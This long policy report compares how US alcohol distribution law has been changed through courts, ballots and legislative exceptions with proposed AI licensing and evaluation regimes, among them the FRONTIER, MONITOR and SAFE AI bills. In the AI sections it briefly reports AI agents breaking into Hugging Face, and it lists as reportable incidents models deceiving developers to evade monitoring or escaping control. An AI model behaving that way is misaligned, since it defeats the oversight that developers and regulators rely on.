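A state could leave the details of a licensing regime to an agency instead of writing them into statute. Whether that would make them easier to update depends partly on whether agency rulemaking has ossified. Supporters of the ossification thesis blame requirements that courts, presidents and Congress have added since the mid-1970s. Some scholars found the thesis convincing enough to propose ending court review of agency rulemaking.

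*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) covers every rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or issued through public notice and comment between 1950 and 1990. It compares the years up to 1975 with the supposedly ossified years that followed. If the thesis were right, the department should have issued fewer rules in the later period, abandoned more proposals, taken longer to complete rules and relied more on informal guidance.

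The evidence for this thesis was mixed and fairly weak. Agencies could still issue rules fairly quickly and in historically large numbers. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), an earlier study by the same researchers, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and largely contradicted the thesis. It suggested that procedural requirements might speed rules up, although the effect could fade or reverse for long-pending proposals.

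Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the Interior study undermines the ossification thesis. His case rests partly on the many specialists in particular agencies who say that ossification causes serious problems.

Both kinds of evidence have gaps. A count of rules misses important rules that agencies never dared to propose, and specialists may remember stalled rules better than completed ones. Contentious rules may well face long delays, but the data don't support the stronger claim that procedure has paralysed agencies in general.

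Technical details should therefore be easier to update in agency rules than in a statute. But an agency also has to want to change, and Texas's alcohol agency barely improved between its two critical reviews.

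## What has succeeded in changing alcohol distribution law?

Courts have struck down several alcohol rules that fixed prices or favoured local firms. Voters in Washington State chose to close the state-run liquor shops. Legislatures have more often kept their rules and added exceptions for small producers.

### The wholesaler that charged too little

In July 1978 California's alcohol department charged Midcal, a wine wholesaler, with selling 27 cases for less than the price on file for Gallo, a large winery. Midcal admitted the sales and challenged the law.

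California let wine producers fix the price at which wholesalers sold to shops. If a producer didn't, wholesalers had to post prices, and one wholesaler's posted price bound all the others in the area. The state could fine a firm that charged less or revoke its licence, but it neither set the prices nor checked that they were reasonable.

Congress allowed states to authorise this kind of price-fixing in 1937 and withdrew that permission in 1975. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that California's system violated the Sherman Act, the main federal law against restraints of trade. A state may replace competition with regulation if it states that policy clearly and actively supervises it. California had stated its policy but did not supervise the pricing, and the Court refused to let a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" protect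 private price-fixing. The Court also rejected a defence based on the Twenty-first Amendment because it saw no evidence that the system reduced drinking or kept small shops in business.

California's alcohol department accepted defeat in the state courts, but a retailers' association with more than 3,000 members took the case to the Supreme Court in its place.

In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court used the same test to strike down a New York law that let liquor wholesalers control retail prices. But in another case, the Court explained that a state alcohol law isn't invalid merely because it might reduce competition. The challenger must show that the law, as written, irreconcilably conflicts with federal antitrust policy. Many states still had a post-and-hold rule forty years after *Midcal*.

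A state can also pass the test by getting more involved. In *Midcal*, the Court noted that a state liquor monopoly would be immune. It also cited an earlier decision upholding a California law that let car dealers protest plans for a competing dealership. That law survived because the state held a hearing on each protest. Active supervision prevents firms from setting prices unchecked, but the supervised rule can still protect existing firms.

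### Small wineries and a national chain

*Granholm v. Heald* (2005) ended Michigan's and New York's discrimination against out-of-state wineries. The case began with some very small businesses, including Domaine Alfred, a California winery that made 3,000 cases a year and couldn't fill orders from Michigan. Even if it had found a wholesaler there, the markup would have made the sales uneconomic. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the number of licensed wine wholesalers had fallen from 1,600 to 600 between 1984 and 2002, while the number of wineries had more than tripled in thirty years. Many wineries were by then too small to interest a wholesaler.

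Michigan and New York argued that direct shipping would help minors buy wine and make taxes harder to collect. But about 26 states already allowed some direct shipping and reported no problem with minors, and Michigan itself let more than 7,000 retailers deliver alcohol to homes. The wineries won five to four.

In the same opinion, the Court called the three-tier system "unquestionably legitimate". A state could therefore comply by letting out-of-state wineries ship or stopping its own wineries from shipping. Most seem to have preferred to open their markets. By May 2020, 45 states and the District of Columbia allowed some direct shipping, according to Clark Hill's *Sixth Circuit Upholds Michigan's Prohibition Against Direct to Consumer Wine Shipments* (2020). *Granholm* was not the only cause, because direct sales had already doubled in the late 1990s.

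Some states formally opened their markets but made buying out-of-state wine impractical. Kentucky required people to buy it in person, which could mean travelling up to 4,800 miles. JURIST's *Sixth Circuit rules Kentucky wine laws unconstitutional* (2008) reports that a federal appeals court rejected that rule too.

The next big case concerned Tennessee's residency rules for liquor-shop owners. The mildest rule required new owners to have lived in the state for two years. Licences lasted one year, and renewing one required ten years' residence, according to Brewbound's *US Supreme Court Strikes Down Tennessee Residency Requirement*. Someone who had just met the two-year requirement could therefore open a shop but not renew the licence a year later. All of a company's shareholders also had to live in Tennessee, so no publicly traded company could own a liquor shop there.

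The challengers were Total Wine, a national chain owned by Maryland residents, and a couple who had moved from Utah to Memphis, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court strikes down residency requirement for Tennessee liquor retailers*. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that Tennessee issued the licences and declined to appeal after losing in the trial court. The association of existing shops kept fighting, as the industry had in California after the state gave up.

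The association lost seven to two in 2019. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that a residency rule could help ensure that retailers obeyed local laws and norms, but the majority wanted evidence of this. A state alcohol law that discriminates against outsiders now survives only if the state can justify it on health, safety or other legitimate grounds and its main effect is to protect the public rather than local businesses.

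The ruling covered all out-of-state businesses, not only producers. Howe, in *A total victory for Total Wine*, therefore expected it to cause trouble for states that let their own shops ship wine to customers but banned out-of-state shops from doing so.

### The split over out-of-state shops

States have nevertheless won most of these cases. The Ohio Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) counts seven federal appeals courts that have upheld bans on shipping by out-of-state retailers. Six of them reasoned that the bans were valid because they were essential to a three-tier system. This reasoning has some merit, because wine that an Illinois shop ships to a customer in another state bypasses that state's wholesalers and retailers.

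The count makes the states' record look slightly better than it is. Two of the seven decisions, from 2009 and 2010, came before the Supreme Court set out its test in the Tennessee case. The count also omits a 2023 decision by a federal appeals court in New England, which reasoned that nothing inherent in a three-tier system requires retailers to be located in the state.

In May 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held two Ohio wine restrictions unconstitutional in *Block v. Canepa*. One banned out-of-state shops from shipping wine to Ohio customers, though Ohio shops could do so. The other prohibited residents from bringing home more than six bottles of out-of-state wine in any thirty days. Kenneth Miller, an Ohio wine buyer, and House of Glunz, an Illinois wine shop, had sued in 2020.

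Ohio's exceptions for wineries badly damaged its defence. An out-of-state winery could ship up to 288 bottles a year to each Ohio household and sell unlimited amounts to Ohio shops without using a wholesaler. Yet an Ohioan who visited the winery couldn't drive home with more than six bottles. The court concluded that Ohio "does not actually have a three-tier system with respect to wine", so the restrictions could hardly be essential to one.

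The state's health evidence was also weak. Ohio argued that inspectors needed to visit the shops, but its only example of unsafe wine came from an unlicensed producer in Cleveland with a home winemaking kit. It also argued that the shipping ban protected taxes and prices that discouraged drinking, but the defence's expert conceded that Ohio's wine tax was low.

Winning may not help House of Glunz much, because the trial judge could end the discrimination either by letting out-of-state shops ship or by stopping Ohio's shops from shipping. The appeals court left that choice open, although it suggested removing the six-bottle limit.

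In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Review Ohio's Out-Of-State Wine Sales Law*. This left the ruling in force without endorsing it. In May, the Court had also refused to hear two cases that states had won. As a result, New Jersey can keep its ban, while Ohio cannot. Even within the Sixth Circuit, whether a ban is upheld depends on the evidence, since that court upheld Michigan's in 2020.

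### Has the litigation been worth it?

Defenders of the three-tier system think litigation has mostly wasted public money. *The Supreme Court ruled seven years ago* (Bodnovich 2026) argues that years of costly lawsuits since the Tennessee case have done little more than reaffirm state authority. Elias (2016), in an essay for the Center for Alcohol Policy, wrote that the system had "survived and even thrived" since *Granholm*. Legal scholarship offers some support for this view, with *Federalism and Alcohol* (Barker 2025) describing a resurgence of state power over online alcohol sales.

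Bodnovich is largely right about out-of-state shops, though Ohio is an exception. The argument is weaker about litigation in general. Many more states allow wineries to ship now than in 2005, and Tennessee can no longer reserve liquor shops for long-term residents. The existing industry also caused part of the expense of litigation. In both California and Tennessee, the state was ready to stop after losing, but a trade association kept the case going.

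Litigation is slow, however. House of Glunz waited about six years for a ruling that still didn't guarantee it the right to ship alcohol to Ohio.

### Costco goes to the voters

Washington State used to sell spirits through its own shops at prices it set. Costco, the warehouse chain, wanted to sell spirits itself, so in 2010 it backed Initiative 1100, a proposed law that went directly to voters. Supporters had raised $1.2 million by August, and Walmart gave $40,000, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Privatize Liquor Distribution, Initiative 1100 (2010)*.

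Initiative 1100 failed. According to The Washington Times (2011), analysts blamed a competing privatisation measure on the same ballot and a belief that the initiative did too little to help local governments deal with more drinking.

Costco returned the next year with Initiative 1183 and far more money. It spent more than $22 million, a state record for a ballot measure, including a single contribution of $8.9 million, according to Western Washington University's *Costco Breaks Records With $22M To Privatize Liquor*. The Tax Foundation's *Washington State Voters Approve Ending Government Liquor Monopoly* called the campaign "a battle of corporate interests", with Costco supplying the vast majority of the money for the yes side. About 60 percent of the ballots counted on election night were in favour of the measure.

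The new proposal addressed the objections to the old one. Retailers would pay the state 17 percent of their revenue from spirits, and distributors would also pay a fee, according to the Washington House Office of Program Research's *Summary of Initiative 1183* (2011). Another $10 million would go to public safety. Most shops selling spirits would need at least 10,000 square feet of space, which addressed the fear of a liquor shop on every corner. The size rule also kept out many of Costco's smaller competitors, so the proposal could have appealed to both Yandle's Baptists and his bootleggers.

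Two unions, the United Food and Commercial Workers and the Teamsters, sued over Washington's Initiative 1183. They argued that it broke the state's rule against combining several subjects in one initiative, and that Costco had designed other parts of it, on wine distribution and advertising, for its own benefit. A county judge ruled against the initiative and then reversed that decision, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Liquor State Licensing, Initiative 1183 (2011)*.

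Private shops took over in June 2012. The state had expected more than 900 of its employees to lose their jobs and the number of outlets to rise from 328 to 1,428. The number reached about 1,600, according to the Alcohol Research Group, a public health research organisation.

Prices rose as well. The Alcohol Research Group's *Results of Liquor Privatization in Washington State* (2015) reports average increases of 15.5 percent for a 750 ml bottle and 4.7 percent for a 1.75-litre bottle. Prices in neighbouring Oregon and Idaho rose only slightly, so a regional trend doesn't explain Washington's increases. Prices rose most at independent liquor shops and did not rise at big stores such as Costco and Total Wine.

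The fees made higher prices likely. A shop that needs $20 from a bottle to cover its costs and profit must charge about $24.10, because 17 percent of the price goes to the state. Washington had also kept its high taxes on spirits. The Columbian pointed out that state analysts had warned before the vote that prices might rise, but that opponents barely used the argument.

Even Kimball's favourable account, *Privatization that worked*, reports that the average price rose from about $21.60 to $24.08 in the first year, an increase of about $1.50 after inflation.

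The effect on revenue is less clear. The state's budget office had predicted an extra $80 million a year for state and local governments over six years. Alcohol Justice, a campaign group critical of privatisation, agrees that revenue rose at first but attributes this to one-time payments, including the sale of the state's shops. It forecast that revenue would fall later.

Shoppers gained convenience but paid higher prices. In a preliminary draft, Illanes and Moshary (2019) estimated that the change left the median resident worse off. The Alcohol Research Group found that people who had voted yes were 2.59 times as likely as those who had voted no to want to change their vote. The comparison is a little unfair, because people who voted no and disliked the result had no reason to change their vote. But the shift was large enough that the measure would have failed in a second vote.

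Washington's voters replaced one arrangement that was hard to change with another. Most of the independent shops had bought their licences at auction, so, like Tullock's second owner, they would lose what they had paid if the change were reversed.

Initiative 1183 replaced the state's distribution centre with licensed private distributors. It kept licensing and the wholesale tier, and the state still collects a large share of the price of each bottle.

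### Exceptions from the legislature

Legislatures have created exceptions for small producers. A taproom exception lets a brewery sell its own beer on site. Self-distribution lets the brewery deliver to shops and bars without a wholesaler. A direct-shipping permit lets a winery send bottles to customers.

Ohio's direct-shipping law shows how an exception can replace the safeguards that wholesalers supposedly provide. A winery needs a permit and must keep a record of every shipment. It must also send invoices to the tax commissioner and an annual customer list to the alcohol regulator. If a wine turns out to be unsafe, the winery must tell the people who bought it. The law also requires a check of the customer's identification on delivery.

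Small producers pushed for exceptions that let them sell directly because wholesalers often had little interest in their products. Their direct sales cost wholesalers little, which may be why legislatures can agree to the exceptions.

This also suggests that exceptions may weaken opposition to a law by satisfying some of its critics. A brewery that sells everything it makes in its own taproom has little reason to spend money fighting a franchise law. North Carolina's compromise between brewers and wholesalers fits this pattern, since it gave many breweries more outlets but kept the good-cause requirement for larger breweries. Growing breweries that still needed the law changed could then expect less help from the others.

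But an exception also produces evidence against the rule. After letting wineries ship for years, Ohio struggled to explain why the same safeguards wouldn't work for shops. It had even given shipping permits to some out-of-state retailers that owned a wine brand or imported wine. Ohio stopped issuing those permits in 2021 but let existing holders continue, and the court treated the permits as evidence against the ban on shipping by other out-of-state retailers. Michigan had a similar problem in *Granholm* because it allowed home deliveries.

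Some defenders fear a slower kind of erosion. In *The Three-Tier System of Alcohol Control*, Erickson, who ran Oregon's liquor commission from 1996 to 2003, compares the system to the foundation of a house, which owners forget about once they have moved in. Erickson points to Britain, where decades of gradual deregulation left supermarkets buying directly from producers and selling cheap alcohol at all hours. Britain is fair evidence that small changes add up, but weaker evidence about wholesalers, because it also relaxed its controls on when and where shops could sell alcohol.

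An exception weakens a regime most when somebody can use it to challenge the regime in court. House of Glunz could do this because the Constitution limits discrimination against businesses from other states. It has no similar rule against treating large breweries worse than small ones, unless the size limit is a disguised way of favouring local firms. A North Carolina brewery above the threshold therefore can't demand the freedom smaller breweries have. For brewers, exceptions probably do more to preserve the system than to weaken it.

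Legislatures can also take exceptions back, as Virginia did with self-distribution in 1993.

### What the successes share

Wholesalers have the most influence in legislatures, and the biggest changes came from outside them. Dave Infante, who writes about the drinks business, cites analyses by the wholesalers' critics showing that wholesalers give far more to state campaigns than producers or retailers do. That money is less useful in court. Domaine Alfred needed a good legal argument, and the appeals court in Ohio's case wanted evidence about safety from both the state and the wholesalers' association.

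Money mattered more in ballot campaigns. After losing in 2010, Costco spent over $22 million on Initiative 1183 the following year because it expected to profit if the measure passed. Individual shoppers had too little at stake to fund such a campaign. The need for a rich sponsor also affects which laws voters get to choose, as the initiative's minimum shop size suggests. Many states don't let citizens put a law on the ballot.

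Wealth alone isn't enough to change alcohol distribution law. In 2020, Amazon discussed gradually weakening the three-tier system, according to an internal document obtained by the news site Motherboard. Amazon said it never approved or carried out the plan, but the head of the beer wholesalers' association still denounced it. Delivery companies such as DoorDash have found it easier to work within the system by picking up alcohol from licensed shops.

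The successful challengers in court could also rely on a federal standard that state legislators had no power to change, such as the Sherman Act or the constitutional limit on discrimination against out-of-state businesses. Franchise laws are harder to attack on those grounds. They usually apply to brewers from every state, so *Granholm* offers little help, and they restrict when brewers can end contracts rather than letting firms fix prices, so *Midcal* doesn't fit well either. Brewers who want to leave a wholesaler more easily will usually have to persuade the state legislature to change the law.

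## What licensing and evaluation rules for AI exist or are proposed?

Federal control of frontier AI models is mostly informal and newer than the decades-old statutes on which alcohol wholesalers mainly rely. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring permission to release a model, but the Trump administration had persuaded one company to delay a release and forced another to withdraw two models from public use. Members of Congress have drafted three bills that would create formal oversight, one of which would require approval before release. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have AI laws.

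### What the White House did in 2026

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the change in policy to April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump issued an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

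Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Such controls normally restrict who may send sensitive technology abroad, but in this case the public lost access to both models.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead offered a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, so the delay lasted about twelve days.

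The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Roosevelt's liquor codes also came before Congress had legislated, but distillers, their customers and their rivals could read them.

On September 29, Trump signed an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign. The accord contained four commitments but no dates.

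The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for safety measures at a December 3 meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company must do. By December 31, it should form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

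The accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, and there is no deadline for the auditors' findings. A company could therefore meet its December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

### Does this amount to licensing?

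The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In its view, they let the president set the standards for new models, choose who gets early access and decide when the public gets it. The Center doubts that OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. In its hypothetical examples, an administration secretly gives one political party's national committee early access to a model and refuses the other, or holds back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

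The administration's formal position is that its programme is voluntary and that the June 2 order rules out mandatory licensing. But the order's disclaimer covers only what one section of the order authorises, and it does not stop the Commerce Department from using powers it already had under export law.

OpenAI waited for the government's permission before launching GPT-5.6, although no published rule required it to, whereas a licensing system would. The delay is good evidence that the government can influence when a model is released. It is weaker evidence that the government would punish a company for refusing to wait. That inference depends on why the government acted against Anthropic, which may have been because of Mythos's hacking abilities rather than disobedience.

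Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

An informal system is easier to abandon than a statute, because a new president can stop making requests. It is also harder to challenge, because a company contesting the August framework would first have to establish what it requires, whereas Midcal, the California wine wholesaler, could show the Supreme Court exactly how the state's pricing law worked.

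### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and receive companies' reports.

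The bill applies to companies that have trained a model above a compute threshold, or have started to. It sorts them into three tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies:

- A *frontier developer* is any company above the compute threshold.
- A *large frontier developer* also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending.
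- A *very large frontier developer* has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. A company must pass both financial tests to move up. A laboratory that spends $12 billion of its investors' money on a powerful model, uses the model only for its own research and earns $40 million would therefore stay in the lowest tier, while a company with the same model and a popular chatbot could be in the highest.

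The main duties of companies in the lowest tier would include publishing a report before or when they release a new model or significantly change how they offer an existing one. The report would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment made under the company's own safety framework.

They must also tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

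The laboratory that used its model only for research would have no release to report, but it would still have to report incidents.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Fraud by people using a chatbot would not normally count, even if it had many victims.

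### Frameworks and annual audits

A large frontier developer would also have to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would have to explain how the company decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them, uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the model's weights from theft. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks.

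The company would review its framework every year. If it made a significant change, it would have 30 days to publish a justification. At least every three months, it would also send the government a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, unless it agreed on another schedule with the Under Secretary.

Each year the company must hire an outside auditor to check whether it followed its framework. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, interview staff and examine systems, though the company may require the auditor to do this on its premises or take no copies. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

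In this audit, the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its framework. If the framework requires two weeks of testing for hacking ability, the auditor checks that the company tested for two weeks. Under the bill, a different assessor judges whether two weeks is enough.

### Assessment by an independent verification organization

Only a very large frontier developer would need this second assessor, an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

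That judgement would be hard to make about a model that might speed up drug research and might also help someone build a weapon. An IVO would have to compare an uncertain benefit with an uncertain harm, with no common unit for the two, so two competent IVOs could look at the same evidence and disagree. The annual auditor has an easier job because the company's own framework provides the standard.

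An IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. If new information undermined an earlier finding that the company was managing its risks adequately, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report.

If an IVO sends a critical report to a company and the Under Secretary on March 1, the company must tell the IVO in writing by March 15 what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has a week, until March 22 at the latest, to give its opinion on whether those steps are enough. By March 31 the company must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

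### Why an assessment is not permission to release

The company could release a new model on March 10, in the middle of this process. It would have to publish the usual report on the model, but it would not need to wait for the IVO's opinion or ask the Under Secretary, because the bill does not require anyone to approve a release.

The IVO also differs from a licensing authority in that it assesses how a company manages risk across all its frontier models and need not judge each one before launch. The company follows the procedure in its own framework to decide whether to release a model.

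A company could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or misleading the government about its own response, but the listed violations do not include ignoring a recommendation. The bill requires the Under Secretary to make rules about when corrective action is mandatory, but that requirement appears among the provisions for licensing IVOs and may not apply to developers.

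The bill's registration requirement is the closest thing to a licence for developers. A large frontier developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement covers details such as the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting a complete one, so filing it is more like registering a business than applying for permission to operate.

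An unfavourable assessment could still have serious consequences. Customers, investors and insurers could read the published version, and an injured person might use it in a lawsuit. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who would then decide whether to stop the model.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to companies in every tier, including laboratories with little revenue, which would not face audits or IVO assessments.

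The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could request a hearing within ten days of receiving the order. The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide the matter within 30 days of the request, and would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supported the order.

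A final order would require a written finding explaining the facts and reasons behind it, and would lapse unless the Secretary renewed it. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, the company could challenge the provisional order there only on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

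An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, in general, later models trained largely on its outputs. Without that provision, a company could retrain a suspended model slightly and release it under another name.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been law in June, Anthropic could have asked whether the export controls were in effect an emergency order issued outside this procedure. The administration might have replied that it acted on other national security grounds, which the bill would not necessarily exclude. So the bill would limit informal control of releases but probably not end it.

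### The bills after the midterms

The original FRONTIER Act did not advance quickly. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in late August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In mid-September, Congress still had no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump signed the voluntary accord two weeks later.

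*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Any bill not passed by then will have to start again in the new Congress. To enact a law, Democrats will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and an original cosponsor, has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although he and Trahan are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call Trahan's version the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have overridden many state rules on the same subjects, but none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

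In the Senate, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill also relies on IVOs, but it requires approval before a company can release an advanced model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government must find a reason to stop a release. A slow or understaffed regulator might therefore miss a dangerous model under the FRONTIER Act and hold up a safe one under the MONITOR Act.

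A 2023 framework from the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. Applicants would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. GPT-4 is now far behind the most capable models, so a law that named it would already need updating.

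The third bill, from the House, would take assessment away from private firms. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy presented it on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Their SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

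The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to approval in under two weeks, so a company could release many models before those measures applied.

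### State and European law

The states acted before Congress. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws that the federal bill introduced in July most closely resembled. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois's bill came shortly before an earlier draft of the federal bill, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The June draft included whistleblower protections that the July version omitted.

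California's law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours. California does not require an outside audit or state approval before release. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but may decide how much to rely on them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act kept much of California's approach and added mandatory outside checks.

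The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but they do not need approval before release. An accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The legal duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

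Some high-risk AI systems, such as those that form part of a medical device, may need a certificate from an outside assessor called a "notified body" before anyone can sell them. Notified bodies are usually private testing firms approved by a national authority, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the one it uses. Developers of most other high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, can assess their own products.

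The Act originally scheduled the high-risk rules for August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Notified bodies are the closest existing parallel to a compulsory wholesaler, because some manufacturers cannot sell their products without a certificate from one. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have a guaranteed customer but no power to keep a product off the market.

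### What the developers want

The leading developers now ask for regulation. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI recently called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues report. Anthropic backed California's SB 53 in 2025, while it was still a bill. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the companies' support and considered truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Schiff wanted legislation requiring every company to accept them.

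Developers may sincerely want protection from dangerous models and still benefit commercially from the rules. A company that has already hired an auditor under the September accord has reason to want its competitors to pay for one too. A single federal standard would also be cheaper to follow than several state laws. Anthropic has a further reason to want a statutory procedure. If the government had used the FRONTIER Act's procedure in June, the company would have received a hearing and a written explanation.

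Fixed costs usually favour the biggest companies. If an annual audit costs $5 million, it would take about 0.15 percent of the yearly AI spending of a developer that spends $10 billion over three years, and 1.5 percent for one that spends $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this advantage by exempting smaller companies from audits and reserving IVO assessments for the largest. The bill would therefore do little to keep out start-ups, at least until they grow.

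The developers support regulation in general, but that is weak evidence of which bill they would accept. A published framework largely records decisions a company makes for itself, whereas the MONITOR Act would let the government overrule the most important of those decisions.

### The main approaches compared

| Approach | Who decides on release? | Who assesses, and who pays? | What happens on failure? |
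|---|---|---|---|
| White House practice, summer 2026 | The company, under government pressure | The government, under an unpublished framework | A delayed launch or, in Anthropic's case, export controls |
| September accord | The company | An external auditor hired by the company | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The company, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | An auditor and, for the largest companies, an IVO, both hired by the company | Fines for breaking the bill's rules; suspension only for imminent catastrophic risk |
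| MONITOR Act | The government, which must approve the release | IVOs | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The company, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks the release | Government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary can block the release |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The company, at its own expense | Fines for breaking the law's rules |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The company | The company, with outside evaluators under the voluntary code, at its own expense | Fines or restrictions imposed by the Commission |
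| EU rules for AI in medical devices and similar products | The company, once it has any certificate it needs | A notified body chosen and paid by the manufacturer | No certificate and no sale |

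## Could licensed AI evaluators become a protected middle tier?

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, independent verification organizations (IVOs) would start with a licence and guaranteed customers, as alcohol wholesalers did. They would also have a shield against lawsuits, which franchise laws don't give wholesalers. But they would lack the protections wholesalers won later, most importantly against dismissal.

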